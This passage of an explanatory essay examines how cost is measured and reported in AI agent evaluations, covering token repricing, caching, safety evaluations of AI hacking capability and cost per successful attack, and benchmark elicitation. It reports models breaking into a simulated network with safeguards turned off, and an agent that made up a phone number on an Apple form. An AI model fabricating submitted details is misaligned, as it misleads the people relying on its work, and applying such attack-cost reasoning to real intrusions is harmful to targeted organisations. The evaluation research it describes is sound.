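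This answers much of the objection, but research on agents doesn't fit neatly into either use. Someone studying whether reflection or debugging helps an agent isn't buying anything, yet the 2024 paper recommends controlling for cost in that research too.

Price changes matter less in that kind of study because the researcher can run every design on the same model. If all of the model's prices fall by the same proportion, the cost ratios between designs stay the same, as with the HumanEval agents. A cut to the output price alone would change the ratios, since designs differ in how much output they generate, but the effect would usually be smaller. The objection is strongest when agents run on models from different companies, as they do on HAL and most other leaderboards.

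### Repricing an old result

For those comparisons, Kapoor and colleagues propose that evaluators publish input and output token counts alongside the dollar cost. Readers can then enter current prices and redraw the frontier. The team built a simple web page for doing this.

Suppose an evaluator tests two agents, A and B, on the same tasks. B's model costs more per token, but B uses fewer tokens. After the test, B's provider cuts its prices by 80%.

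| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent B after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 58% | 58% |
| Input tokens | 10 million | 4 million | 4 million |
| Output tokens | 1 million | 0.5 million | 0.5 million |
| Input price per million | $2 | $15 | $3 |
| Output price per million | $10 | $75 | $15 |
| Total cost | $30.00 | $97.50 | $19.50 |

At the original prices, A dominates B because it is two points more accurate and costs less than a third as much. If the evaluator plots tokens instead of dollars, both agents are on the frontier, since A is more accurate and B uses fewer than half as many tokens. After the price cut, both are also on the dollar frontier.

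A reader who saw only the original dollar figures would need B's old prices to work out the effect of the cut. With the token counts, the reader can quickly calculate that effect and how large a cut B needs to join the frontier. B's prices would have to fall by more than 69%, so a 60% cut, which would bring its cost to $39, would leave it dominated.

### Cached input and different providers

Input and output token counts are no longer enough to reprice most agent runs, because agents reread so much cached text. Suppose both providers charge a tenth of the normal input price for cached tokens, a discount the table above ignored. Depending on how much of its input came from the cache, A would cost between $12 and $30, and B would cost between $8.70 and $19.50 after the 80% price cut. These ranges overlap, so a reader who knows only the total input can't tell which agent is cheaper. If A used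 the cache for all its input and B didn't use it at all, A would dominate B even after the cut.

Real discounts vary more than this. At the list prices given earlier, a cached token costs a tenth of the input price with GPT-6 Astra and a fortieth with Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic also has several prices for storing text in the cache. Readers can therefore reprice a run properly only if the report lists ordinary input, cached reads and cache storage separately.

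Gundlach and colleagues took old input and output prices from archived web pages, but had no historical prices for cached tokens, which make up a significant part of the cost on SWE-bench Verified. They used current prices for cached tokens instead. This is probably a reasonable approximation for closed models, because their other prices rarely change.

Recalculating a run's cost with another provider's prices is riskier. The share of input read from the cache could change, because it depends partly on how long the provider keeps the cache. The model may also be slightly different. The HAL team found that aggregators such as OpenRouter could serve versions of a model with different quantization under the same name. Quantization stores the numbers inside a model less precisely, which saves memory but can make its answers worse. A report that combines the accuracy measured with one provider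 and the price charged by a cheaper one may therefore describe an agent that nobody has tested.

### When the benchmark doesn't match real use

Token counts can also be correct but misleading if a benchmark uses a model differently from how people would. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about novels of 50,000 to over a million words. It sends the model each novel once, with all 5 to 100 questions about it. A person using a chatbot would more likely ask one question at a time, and the model would have to process the novel again for each.

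The difference matters when a developer is choosing between two ways to build such a chatbot. One sends the whole novel to the model, while the other, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), searches the novel for relevant passages and sends only those. Kapoor and colleagues found the two about equally accurate. RAG cost half as much as sending the whole novel under NovelQA's procedure, but less than a twentieth as much when questions were asked separately. A developer who relied on the benchmark would have overestimated RAG's relative cost tenfold.

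Caching has probably narrowed this gap since 2024. Asking 20 questions together about a 100,000-token novel means processing it once, while asking them separately means processing it 20 times, or 2 million tokens. If the last 19 readings come from a cache at a tenth of the price, the total cost equals that of 290,000 uncached tokens, about three times the benchmark's figure instead of 20 times. But the novel may no longer be in the cache if a reader returns to it the next day.

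Kapoor and colleagues conclude that buyers need separate benchmarks, or at least separate versions of existing ones. NovelQA is a good test of how well models handle long texts, as its designers intended, but changing the price table would not make it a good guide to the cost of running a chatbot.

### Other ways to measure cost

Dollar costs change for reasons unrelated to an agent's design, so an evaluator might prefer to measure resource use instead. The main options are tokens, computation, energy and time.

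Token counts don't change when prices do, which makes them useful for comparing runs of the same model over time. But a token doesn't represent a fixed amount of text or computation across models, because models split text differently and larger models do more calculation for each token.

Epoch AI reports that on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% accuracy in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same accuracy in December 2025. Token use fell almost ninefold, but the cost fell only about threefold because each GPT-5.2 token cost about three times as much. A chart of token counts would have made the improvement look about three times as large as it was for a buyer.

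A single token total also adds up tokens with very different prices. At Fable's list prices, writing one token costs as much as rereading 200 cached ones. An agent that writes 1,000 more tokens to reread 100,000 fewer cached ones would lower its total by 99,000 tokens, but its cost would rise by two cents, because the extra writing costs four cents and the reduced rereading saves only two.

Price per token is a poor guide to what an agent will cost. On *AstaBench*, a simple agent loop running Gemini 2.5 Flash cost 71 cents per problem and scored 15.3%. The same loop running o3, which has a higher price per token, cost 16 cents and scored 39.4%. Models with cheaper tokens often took more steps or got stuck repeating themselves.

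**Computation**, the number of arithmetic operations a run requires, would suit researchers best. It doesn't depend on prices, and it accounts for differences in model size. But outsiders can't calculate it for most leading models, because developers don't publish the models' size or design.

Even when a model's design is public, the amount of computation it uses can be a poor guide to its price. In 2024, Mistral promoted Mixtral 8x22B with a chart that used active parameters as a stand-in for cost. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and Mixtral models use only some of them for each token. By this measure, the smaller Mixtral 8x7B cost about the same to run as Meta's Llama 2 13B. But Kapoor and colleagues found that in June 2024 the provider Anyscale charged twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B as for Llama 2 13B. One likely reason is that a provider has to keep all of a model's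 parameters in memory, not only the active ones.

Kapoor and colleagues suspect that Mistral chose active parameters as its measure of cost because this made its models look better than competing models that use all their parameters for every token. If each developer could choose its own measure, buyers would learn very little from a chart of accuracy against cost. Dollars are a better measure in this respect because a developer can improve its position on cost only by charging less.

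**Energy** matters to anyone concerned with the environmental effects of AI, but it is no more stable than price. The same run uses less electricity on newer chips, and better models also reduce energy use. Gundlach and colleagues cite Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2025), who measured a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency between 2023 and 2025 after controlling for hardware. Someone running an open model on their own computer can measure its electricity use, but a customer using a company's servers usually can't, because other customers share the hardware and the provider doesn't report energy use for each request.

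**Time** matters to anyone waiting for an answer, and an agent that takes three hours may be useless for customer service however cheap it is. But running time depends on how busy the provider is, and HAL's timings were unreliable because it ran tests in parallel. Time and dollar cost can also move in opposite directions, since a user can spend more to finish sooner by running several agents at once, or pay less by accepting a slower batch service. Time should therefore be reported alongside dollar cost, but can't replace it.

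### A frozen price list

An evaluator can also keep measuring cost in dollars but calculate every result from one dated price list. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) does this for its AstaBench leaderboard. As on HAL, the software multiplies each agent's token counts by fixed prices. Ai2 takes these prices from a saved copy of a public, volunteer-maintained list. For custom models that aren't on the list, Ai2 uses a hosting company's standard rates for models of that size.

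Ai2 calls this a time-invariant cost, because two agents with the same token use on the same model get the same cost even if their developers tested them months apart. Without the frozen price list, an agent run on o3 before the price cut would appear five times as expensive as an identical agent run afterwards.

A reported cost can still change, because Ai2 may replace the price list from time to time and then recalculate every earlier result. It can recalculate them only because it kept the token records. A list has to change eventually, since an old one has no prices for new models. Adding only the new models' prices would mix prices from different dates, so recalculating everything is better.

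AstaBench's costs include discounts for cached text but not for batch processing or slower service. This treats all agents alike, but a buyer who can wait may pay less than the leaderboard shows. The leaderboard also doesn't reflect price cuts until Ai2 updates its price list. If a provider cut a model's price by 80%, agents running on that model would be listed at five times their new cost until the update.

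## Should safety evaluations ignore cost?

Safety evaluators have good reason to spend much more on a test than ordinary benchmarks allow, because a low spending limit can hide what a model can do. But this doesn't justify leaving the test's cost out of the results. The cost per successful attack may matter more than the success rate if an attacker can cheaply try again, though it hardly matters if one failure would ruin the attack.

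### Why evaluators want to know the most a model can do

A company choosing a coding agent wants to know what the agent will achieve for a reasonable sum, while a safety evaluator wants to know whether a model could, for example, carry out a serious cyberattack. The evaluator's answer affects whether the developer releases the model and with what safeguards. Overestimating the model leads the developer to take some unnecessary precautions, but underestimating it may lead the developer to release something dangerous without enough protection.

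A benchmark's budget can cause the second mistake. McFadyen and colleagues collected the limits used in dozens of published evaluations. In the paper that introduced SWE-Bench Pro, agents had 50 turns and $2 per attempt. A criminal trying to break into a company's network wouldn't stop after spending $2, and a government's hackers could outspend any benchmark.

Attackers also benefit from falling prices. If costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year, the rate discussed earlier, an attack that takes $10,000 of computing today would cost $1,000 to $2,000 in a year. A developer who has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) can't take them back when attacks become cheaper.

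For these reasons, safety evaluators work hard on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. The UK's AISI turns off the safeguards that normally block hacking requests to assess a model's maximum capability, and reports that this practice is common in tests of the most advanced models.

Under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), developers of the most advanced models should use state-of-the-art elicitation, for example by adjusting test-time compute. But the elicitation should also match what misuse actors in a given risk scenario could realistically do. To apply that standard, evaluators need some idea of how much those actors could spend.

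The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, has published cost comparisons alongside security tests. In its 2025 evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, CAISI reported that one American model performed as well as DeepSeek's best model and cost 35% less on average.

Company safety rules can leave out cost altogether. OpenAI places a model in its highest cybersecurity risk category, "Critical", if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. A model that can do either meets this definition whether an attack costs $50 or $5 million.

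### What larger budgets revealed

McFadyen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that ordinary limits hide ability. They added AISI's results from two cybersecurity tests to the six models and five benchmarks described earlier, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks. One test consists of 71 short hacking exercises, and the other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network.

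Each run could use between 5 million and 100 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. To let the agents work that long, the software replaced the older part of a conversation with a summary whenever the conversation passed 130,000 tokens. On the five main benchmarks, a separate model ended a run if the agent submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row.

The table shows the average gain when the budget rises from the largest that evaluators typically use to the limit in this study. McFadyen and colleagues did not calculate it for the two cyber tests.

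| Benchmark | Largest typical budget (tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain | Models still improving at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | Some |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | Mostly newer ones |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | All six |
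| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | Some |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | None |
| Short hacking exercises | – | 50 million | – | All ten |
| The Last Ones (network attack) | – | 100 million | – | Three of five |

A model counts as "still improving" if its score was rising by at least one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens. This threshold is low, so all six models meet it on Terminal-Bench despite the small gain.

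The FrontierMath gain was only one or two of the 12 problems and varied widely between models. Humanity's Last Exam gives firmer evidence because it had 100 questions.

HealthBench scores stayed flat even at about 600 times the usual budget, but that doesn't prove the models had reached their maximum. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten separate runs, the share of conversations with at least one answer above the median score rose from 50% to 78%. This overstates the benefit to a user, who would have to know which of the ten answers was best, but it shows that the result depends on how an agent uses its tokens.

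The cyber tests are the clearest evidence for large budgets. AISI found that no model could solve about 8% of its short exercises with a budget below 10 million tokens. The Last Ones, a longer test, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with less than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who had stopped at 2.5 million, AISI's earlier limit for the short exercises, would have concluded that no model could complete The Last Ones.

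Newer models solved harder tasks, and they also used fewer output tokens on four of the six benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues compared task by task. Some tasks that older models could already solve therefore became cheaper.

### Two accounts of the software results

AISI's summary of this research seems to contradict the paper. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%, whereas McFadyen and colleagues report gains of 1.3 points on Terminal-Bench and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro, and say both benchmarks have little room for improvement.

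AISI starts at a budget of 1 million tokens, while the paper starts at the top of the range that other evaluators use, which is 7.3 million for Terminal-Bench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. On SWE-Bench Pro, the budgets covered by the two accounts don't overlap. Both accounts can be right if scores rise quickly over the first several million tokens and then level off.

AISI's figures are also probably relative increases, while the paper's are in percentage points. AISI reports a 22% gain on Humanity's Last Exam. If that meant percentage points, it would be larger than the paper's 11.9-point gain, even though the paper covers a wider range of budgets. For a model that ends up solving 66% of tasks, a relative increase of 25% is about 13 points.

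Which account is more useful depends on the limit an evaluator would otherwise have used. Terminal-Bench gives agents between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours per task, which McFadyen and colleagues converted into roughly 1 million to 7.3 million tokens. Half the tasks allow 15 minutes or less, so AISI's starting point is closer to the limit on a typical task. For SWE-Bench Pro, a limit of 50 turns is about 473,000 tokens and a limit of 250 turns is about 16 million. A larger budget would add little at 250 turns, but an evaluator who allows only 50 may miss a lot.

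The paper's abstract adds to the confusion by listing Terminal-Bench among the benchmarks where larger budgets substantially improve performance. That is true when the starting budget is 1 million tokens, but not when it is 7.3 million.

### How the budget changes the trend

AISI also measures progress in hacking with a time horizon. A model has a time horizon of one hour if it has an 80% chance of succeeding at tasks that take a skilled person one hour. AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the time horizon of the best current models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

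The budget affects the estimated speed of progress as well. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's earlier estimates of how long the time horizon takes to double. In November 2025 the estimate was eight months. By February 2026 it had fallen to 4.7 months, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI finds that the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A trend that much steeper would turn a doubling time of 4.7 months into about 2.9. (This is only an illustration, because the 4.7-month estimate covers a longer period.)

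The difference in dollars between the budgets is small for anyone planning a crime, so an evaluator who wants to know what attackers could do has no reason to stop at the smaller budget. If 98% of the tokens are cached, as in the coding runs described earlier, 2.5 million tokens would cost between $0.90 and $2.50 at Claude Fable 5.2's list prices, and 50 million would cost between $18 and $50.

Models probably fail some of the longer tasks for reasons other than budget, though. AISI finds that the tokens needed for a task grow roughly in proportion to the time it takes a person, or somewhat more slowly. If budget were the only limit, 20 times as many tokens should extend the time horizon at least 20-fold, but it grew only sevenfold.

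The time horizon is also a rough measure. AISI points out that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but they easily complete others that people find hard, so a model with a 14-hour horizon can't necessarily do every 14-hour hacking job.

### What feedback does to a score

Some of the study's gains depend on information a real user might not have. In one of the two conditions described earlier, the agent learned whether each answer was correct.

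On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting more answers raised the score by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. The other three benchmarks also showed somewhat larger gains with feedback, but those differences weren't statistically significant.

A score with feedback therefore measures whether a model can find the answer when a reliable check shows whether each attempt has worked. Besides programming, such a check is realistic for formal proofs, which a computer can verify, and perhaps for some hacking, because an attacker usually finds out whether an attempt has succeeded. It's much less realistic for an expert question that the user can't answer. Someone who asks for advice and gets 12 different replies doesn't know which to follow.

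Even the scores without feedback give the model some help, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, including one that the model later replaced with a wrong answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. HealthBench scores fell the most, because models often found a good answer and then made it worse. SWE-Bench Pro scores didn't change, because models that found a correct fix kept it. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

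A generous score can still be useful to a safety evaluator as an upper estimate for the scaffold and budget tested. But if the evaluator doesn't say that the agent received feedback, readers may assume that an ordinary user would get the same result.

### What a low success rate can cost

The evidence so far supports spending more on safety tests, but it doesn't support leaving their cost out of reports. The security company Irregular argues that cost is part of what determines how dangerous a model is. In Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, a leading model solved one hacking challenge in only 1.7% of runs. At $3.81 per run, the expected cost per success was about $224, which many criminals could afford.

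If runs are independent, a 90% chance of at least one success requires about 135 runs, which cost around $515. On a harder challenge in the same article, the model succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or about $965 per success.

Irregular's argument shows why a safety evaluation that omits cost can be falsely reassuring. Suppose a new model succeeds as often as the old one but costs a hundredth as much to run. An attack that used to cost $100,000 would now cost $1,000. A report that gives only success rates would show no change, even though many more people could afford the attack.

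Failures need a cost figure as well. Irregular points out that a task still unsolved after $10,000 of attempts is very different from one that the evaluator gave up on after $2. Statistics can make this more exact. After *n* failures and no successes, with *n* reasonably large, the true success rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Dividing the cost of one run by that rate gives a minimum for the expected cost per success:

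minimum expected cost per success ≈ total spent ÷ 3.

If an evaluator spends $10,000 without a success, a success probably costs at least $3,300. This estimate applies only to the agent and run length the evaluator used. A better scaffold or longer runs could succeed for less.

The dollar figures in Irregular's article are uncertain. One success in 24 runs would give a rate of 4.16%. If that was the result, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost per success anywhere from about $190 to $38,000. When successes are rare, each one is expensive to obtain, and estimating its cost takes many runs.

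The estimate also depends on when the evaluator stops a failing run. On the harder challenge, successful runs cost only $7.15 on average, while failed runs continued to the limit of 1,000 steps. If every successful run finished before it had cost $10, an attacker who abandoned each attempt at $10 would pay about $240 per success instead of $965. A generous limit can therefore overstate the cost of an attack, though a low limit can make the attack look impossible.

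Irregular recommends leaving a margin for such differences, because attackers may have better agents than the evaluator. Other attackers may be unable to reproduce the evaluator's scaffold, and they would have to pay more for each success or might never get one.

### When cost is the wrong measure

Expected cost per success applies to an attacker who can keep trying. As Irregular explains, this fits criminals who attack many systems and don't care which ones they get into. A failed attempt often leaves the target unchanged, and the attacker may face few consequences because it's hard to prove who was responsible.

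A low cost per run doesn't help much in an attack on one closely watched target. The first failed attempt may alert the defenders, who can then block the method for good. If the attacker is working for a government, a failure could also cause a diplomatic crisis. The attacker therefore needs a high chance of success within very few attempts, and can't buy more of them. With a 1.7% success rate and three attempts, the chance of getting in is only 5%, whether a run costs $4 or 4 cents.

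An evaluator therefore has to decide what kind of attack the test represents before choosing what to report. For attacks on many targets at once, cost per success is the better measure. For an attack on a single protected target, the evaluator should report the agent's chances of succeeding on the first attempt and of getting caught.

Most current tests can't measure what it would cost an agent to succeed against active defenders. AISI says that its simulated networks lack such defenders and don't penalise an agent for setting off alerts. A low cost per success on such a network may depend on noisy, repeated attempts that real defenders would stop. Adding defenders could raise the cost or make success impossible, and the existing results don't show which.

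### GPT-6.2 Astra and a hardened network

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network so far. The network took five months to build. Its designers followed many of the usual recommendations for securing a network and, unlike in AISI's earlier tests, did not deliberately include a way in.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models.

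Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the costs.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

AISI tried to find the most the models could do and also reported what that cost, which made its results more informative about the danger. The two Astra models had the same success rate, but the newer one needed about 60% less money and 64% less time. A gang could pay for the computing with a few hundred dollars, so lack of money is unlikely to stop it. Getting past the safeguards and learning how to run such an agent may be harder.

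GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so the result matters even for attacks where a single failure would have serious consequences. This record suggests a true success rate of at least 78% on this network, with 95% confidence. The runs are much weaker evidence about other networks, because they all attacked the same one.

An attack on a real company could cost more than $168, or fail at any price. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the test network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Similarly, how much we can conclude from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures depends on how much AISI spent before stopping.

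### Where the disagreement is real

Much of the dispute comes from confusing reporting how much an evaluation spent with limiting how much it can spend. The strong case for maximal elicitation is a reason to object to the $2 limit on SWE-Bench Pro, but not to reporting that limit.

People who worry about hidden capabilities should want more of this information. Of the 61 sources whose test conditions McFadyen and colleagues examined, 42 did not state a token limit and 57 did not state a cost limit. Some of those evaluations may have had no limit, but a reader who sees a low score can't tell whether the model couldn't do the task or ran out of tokens.

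Nobody can measure what a model can do "at any cost", because every evaluation has to stop at some limit. AISI says that one recent model used up to a billion tokens on a test of rebuilding software and made progress that earlier models could not. McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a minimum because they used one simple scaffold and did not try to get the best out of each model.

Controlling cost can conflict with finding the most that a model can do. To measure progress between generations, McFadyen and colleagues recommend using the same test procedure and the same wide range of budgets for every model. But an evaluator looking for one model's limit may need to build a scaffold especially for it and spend more on whichever approach works, which can make the result impossible to compare with older ones.

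Doing both takes money. Five runs at each of the 71 hacking exercises, with 50 million tokens per run, would cost at most $6,300 to $17,700 per model at Fable's list prices, again assuming 98% of the tokens are cached. A government institute or a large AI company can easily afford that, but a small research group may have to choose one.

People can also reasonably disagree about whether a danger threshold should include a price. Leaving it out, as OpenAI does, accounts for well-funded attackers and future price cuts. Including it would separate an attack that thousands of people could afford from one that only a few governments could. One solution is to base the threshold on ability alone, and use cost to judge how many people could exploit the model and how soon. A model that succeeds only at $5 million per attack would still count as dangerous, but the developer would have more time to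 prepare than with one that succeeds for $168.

The joint optimization in the 2024 proposal is the wrong aim for safety evaluators who want to find the upper limit of what agents can do, because choosing a cheap agent could make them miss a capability. Cost still matters, though, because criminals also want to save money. Irregular suggests checking whether a smaller model or a cheaper setting offers more capability per dollar. Evaluators who test only the strongest agent may find the upper limit correctly but overestimate what an attack would cost.

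## Can agents tuned for cost mislead about what is possible?

Agents tuned for cost could mislead about what is possible, but no study has shown this. In the best-documented case, a scaffold that suited the model badly caused published results to fall far short of what the model could do. The agent that replaced it was more accurate and cheaper.

The objection starts from the fact that researchers build what leaderboards reward. If leaderboards reward low cost, researchers will shorten prompts, stop runs early and pick small models, and most published results will describe such agents. A reader who sees the best of them solve 60% of a benchmark may take 60% as the limit of the technology, even though an agent that nobody built could have solved 90% at ten times the cost.

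Even the most expensive agent is on the Pareto frontier if it is the most accurate, so plotting accuracy against cost doesn't hide expensive agents. But some expensive agents may never be plotted because nobody has a reason to build them. Ranking agents by solved tasks per dollar, or setting a strict spending limit, would make this more likely.

### The CORE-Bench episode

CORE-Bench Hard, one of HAL's nine benchmarks, gives an agent the code and data from 45 published papers. For each one, it must install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the results. It gets credit only if every answer is right. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result in the HAL paper, scoring 51.1% at a cost of $412 in a scaffold called CORE-Agent. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the HAL team ran it in the same scaffold and it scored only 42.2%.

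Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then ran Opus 4.5 in the company's Claude Code and got 77.8%. The HAL team confirmed the result and checked the grading by hand, as it describes in a December post, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. On eight tasks, the automatic grader had penalised tiny rounding differences or rejected a valid reading of the question. A ninth task was impossible because its dataset was no longer online. After these corrections, Claude Code had failed two of the remaining 44 tasks, a score of 95.5%, and the team declared the benchmark solved.

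HAL's leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, has results for four Claude models in both scaffolds. These are the scores before the manual corrections, with the cost of all 45 tasks. (The CORE-Agent results for the two Sonnet models use a high reasoning setting.)

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42.2%, $169 | 77.8%, $87 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4%, $92 | 62.2%, $68 |
| Sonnet 4 | 33.3%, $100 | 46.7%, $66 |
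| Opus 4.1 | 51.1%, $412 | 42.2%, $332 |

With the same model, Opus 4.5, Claude Code solved 16 more tasks than CORE-Agent for about half the money. The cost per solved task fell from $8.89 to $2.49. Each figure comes from a single run, but a gap of 16 tasks out of 45 is very unlikely to be chance. Grading errors can't explain the gap either, because even if all eight corrections had also gone in CORE-Agent's favour, it would have solved 27 of 44 tasks, or 61%. Opus 4.1 did better in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code, but only by four tasks, which could be luck.

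This was a large failure of elicitation, but cost tuning didn't cause it. Nobody had designed CORE-Agent to save money. The HAL team used a standard scaffold so that it could compare models under the same conditions. A developer looking for a cheaper way to run Opus 4.5 would have had good reason to choose Claude Code.

The HAL team isn't sure why the gap was so large. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. *CORE-Bench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes adding such instructions after reading logs of failed runs. One told the agent to work out and install the packages it needed before running any code. With GPT-4o, the added instructions and an automatic check of the answer file raised accuracy on the hard tasks from 6.7% to 21.5%. The same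 instructions may well hinder a model released at the end of 2025.

HAL's cost figures were misleading here too. Before December, a reader could have concluded that solving half of CORE-Bench Hard cost about $400, and that Opus 4.5 was worse at these tasks than Opus 4.1. A published frontier shows the cheapest way anyone has found to reach a score, so the true minimum cost may be much lower.

### What a spending limit can hide

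The 2024 paper also includes a small test of how much a tight budget matters. To save money, the researchers stopped CORE-Agent once it had spent $4 on a task. They then raised the limit to $10 on the 45 papers used for development. Accuracy rose from 26% to 31% with GPT-4o, or about two more tasks, and didn't improve with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The agents usually solved a task early or not at all. With GPT-4o, solved tasks cost 54 cents on average and failed ones cost $2.59.

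A lower spending limit would have been more misleading. When the limit was below about $2.50 per task, GPT-4o-mini scored higher than GPT-4o because its tokens cost less than a twentieth as much, so it could take many more steps. An evaluator who allowed $2 per task would have wrongly concluded that GPT-4o-mini was the more capable model.

Of the CORE-Bench results, this one comes closest to supporting the objection, but the experiment changed only the agent's budget, not its design. It is also weak evidence about newer models, which McFadyen and colleagues found make better use of large budgets. And the $4 limit can't explain CORE-Agent's poor results with Opus 4.5 on HAL, because Opus 4.1 had spent over $9 per task there in the same scaffold.

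### Cheap scaffolds and a missing result

HAL's general-purpose scaffold seems to fit the objection better. It was usually cheaper and less accurate than the specialised ones, so someone who saw only its scores would have underestimated most of the models.

But the team built that scaffold to work on many benchmarks, and the lower cost was a side effect. Low cost is also not a reliable sign of a weak agent. According to HAL's page on *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, the general scaffold scored 33.3% on CORE-Bench for $127. CORE-Agent scored higher but cost a third more, while Claude Code was cheaper and far more accurate than both.

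Kapoor and colleagues left Opus 4.1 out of HAL's results on Online Mind2Web because they estimated that running it would cost about $20,000, half as much as all the runs in the paper combined. GPT-5 has the top score on that benchmark, and nobody knows whether Opus 4.1 would have beaten it.

That gap in the results is a loss, but the missing evaluation would have cost just as much for a leaderboard that ranked agents only by accuracy. The evaluator ran out of money, which can happen whether or not anyone reports or optimizes cost. Because the team published its estimate, readers at least know why the result is missing.

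### Open-world evaluations

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two of the researchers behind the 2024 proposal, have since argued that benchmarks with low budgets can make AI look less capable than it is. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) proposes running open-world evaluations alongside benchmarks. Each evaluation gives an agent one long, messy task, usually in a real setting, and researchers judge the result mainly by reading the agent's logs. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as CAPTCHAs.

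Benchmarks need many tasks to measure average performance, which limits the budget for each task. The original SWE-bench has over 2,000 tasks, so even at a limit of $4 per task, a single evaluation can cost more than $8,000. But one well-funded attempt may be enough to find out whether an agent can do something at all. Carlini spent about $20,000 having Claude agents write a C compiler that could compile the Linux kernel, and a benchmark with hundreds of tasks like that would be too expensive to run.

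Kapoor and colleagues think benchmarks can also overstate ability, because developers can train on any task precise enough to grade automatically. Their case for larger budgets is part of this broader criticism of benchmarks.

### The app experiment

In the first experiment of a project called CRUX, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the publishing process than in the code. The agent had to sign the app, host a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and deal with the reviewers. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold for long-running tasks.

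The agent made a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The agent needed human help five times, but only once through its own fault, when it forgot where to find a password. Apple's rules or a software crash caused the other four. The agent also made up a phone number for Apple's form, which the researchers discovered only later in the logs, and the finished app has a sound switch that does nothing.

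The whole run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and the agent spent nearly all the rest checking whether Apple had replied. The researchers had set it to check every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's default of every 30, according to an essay version of the paper, also called *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. Partway through the wait, without being asked, the agent handed the checks to subagents and began keeping shorter notes, which cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of waiting would have cost about $8,400.

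If the researchers had set a $100 limit, the agent would have submitted the app for $25, spent the other $75 on just over two hours of waiting, and been recorded as a failure. The limit would have hidden the fact that the agent could do the hard part. Tuning the agent for cost would have helped show what it could do, because an agent that checked once an hour could probably have finished the job within the same $100.

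People who want to know the limits of the technology should also care about waste, because an evaluator with a fixed budget can test a cheap agent on longer tasks, or more often, than an expensive one.

### Does this change the 2024 position?

The 2026 paper mostly completes the 2024 work by Kapoor and colleagues. They wanted to know whether a new agent design was really better, and which agent a developer should buy. Both questions call for comparisons at known cost. The 2026 paper is about what an agent can do when money and minor obstacles don't stop it, which doesn't require a comparison.

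Kapoor and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat cost as "a first-class quantity alongside capability", and to report the budget with partial progress so that readers can judge whether more money would have helped. Where possible, they also want evaluators to report a success rate per dollar, or the chance of at least one success in many attempts.

Still, the 2024 paper's claim that useful agent evaluations must control for cost, even for readers who don't care about money, is now too broad. It holds for comparisons between agents, but a demonstration that something is possible only needs to report its cost. The app experiment did that without controlling for cost, since it had one agent, one full run and no simpler baseline with the same budget. That was reasonable because the researchers weren't claiming that OpenClaw was better than another scaffold, and they say that tests like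 this can't rank agents.

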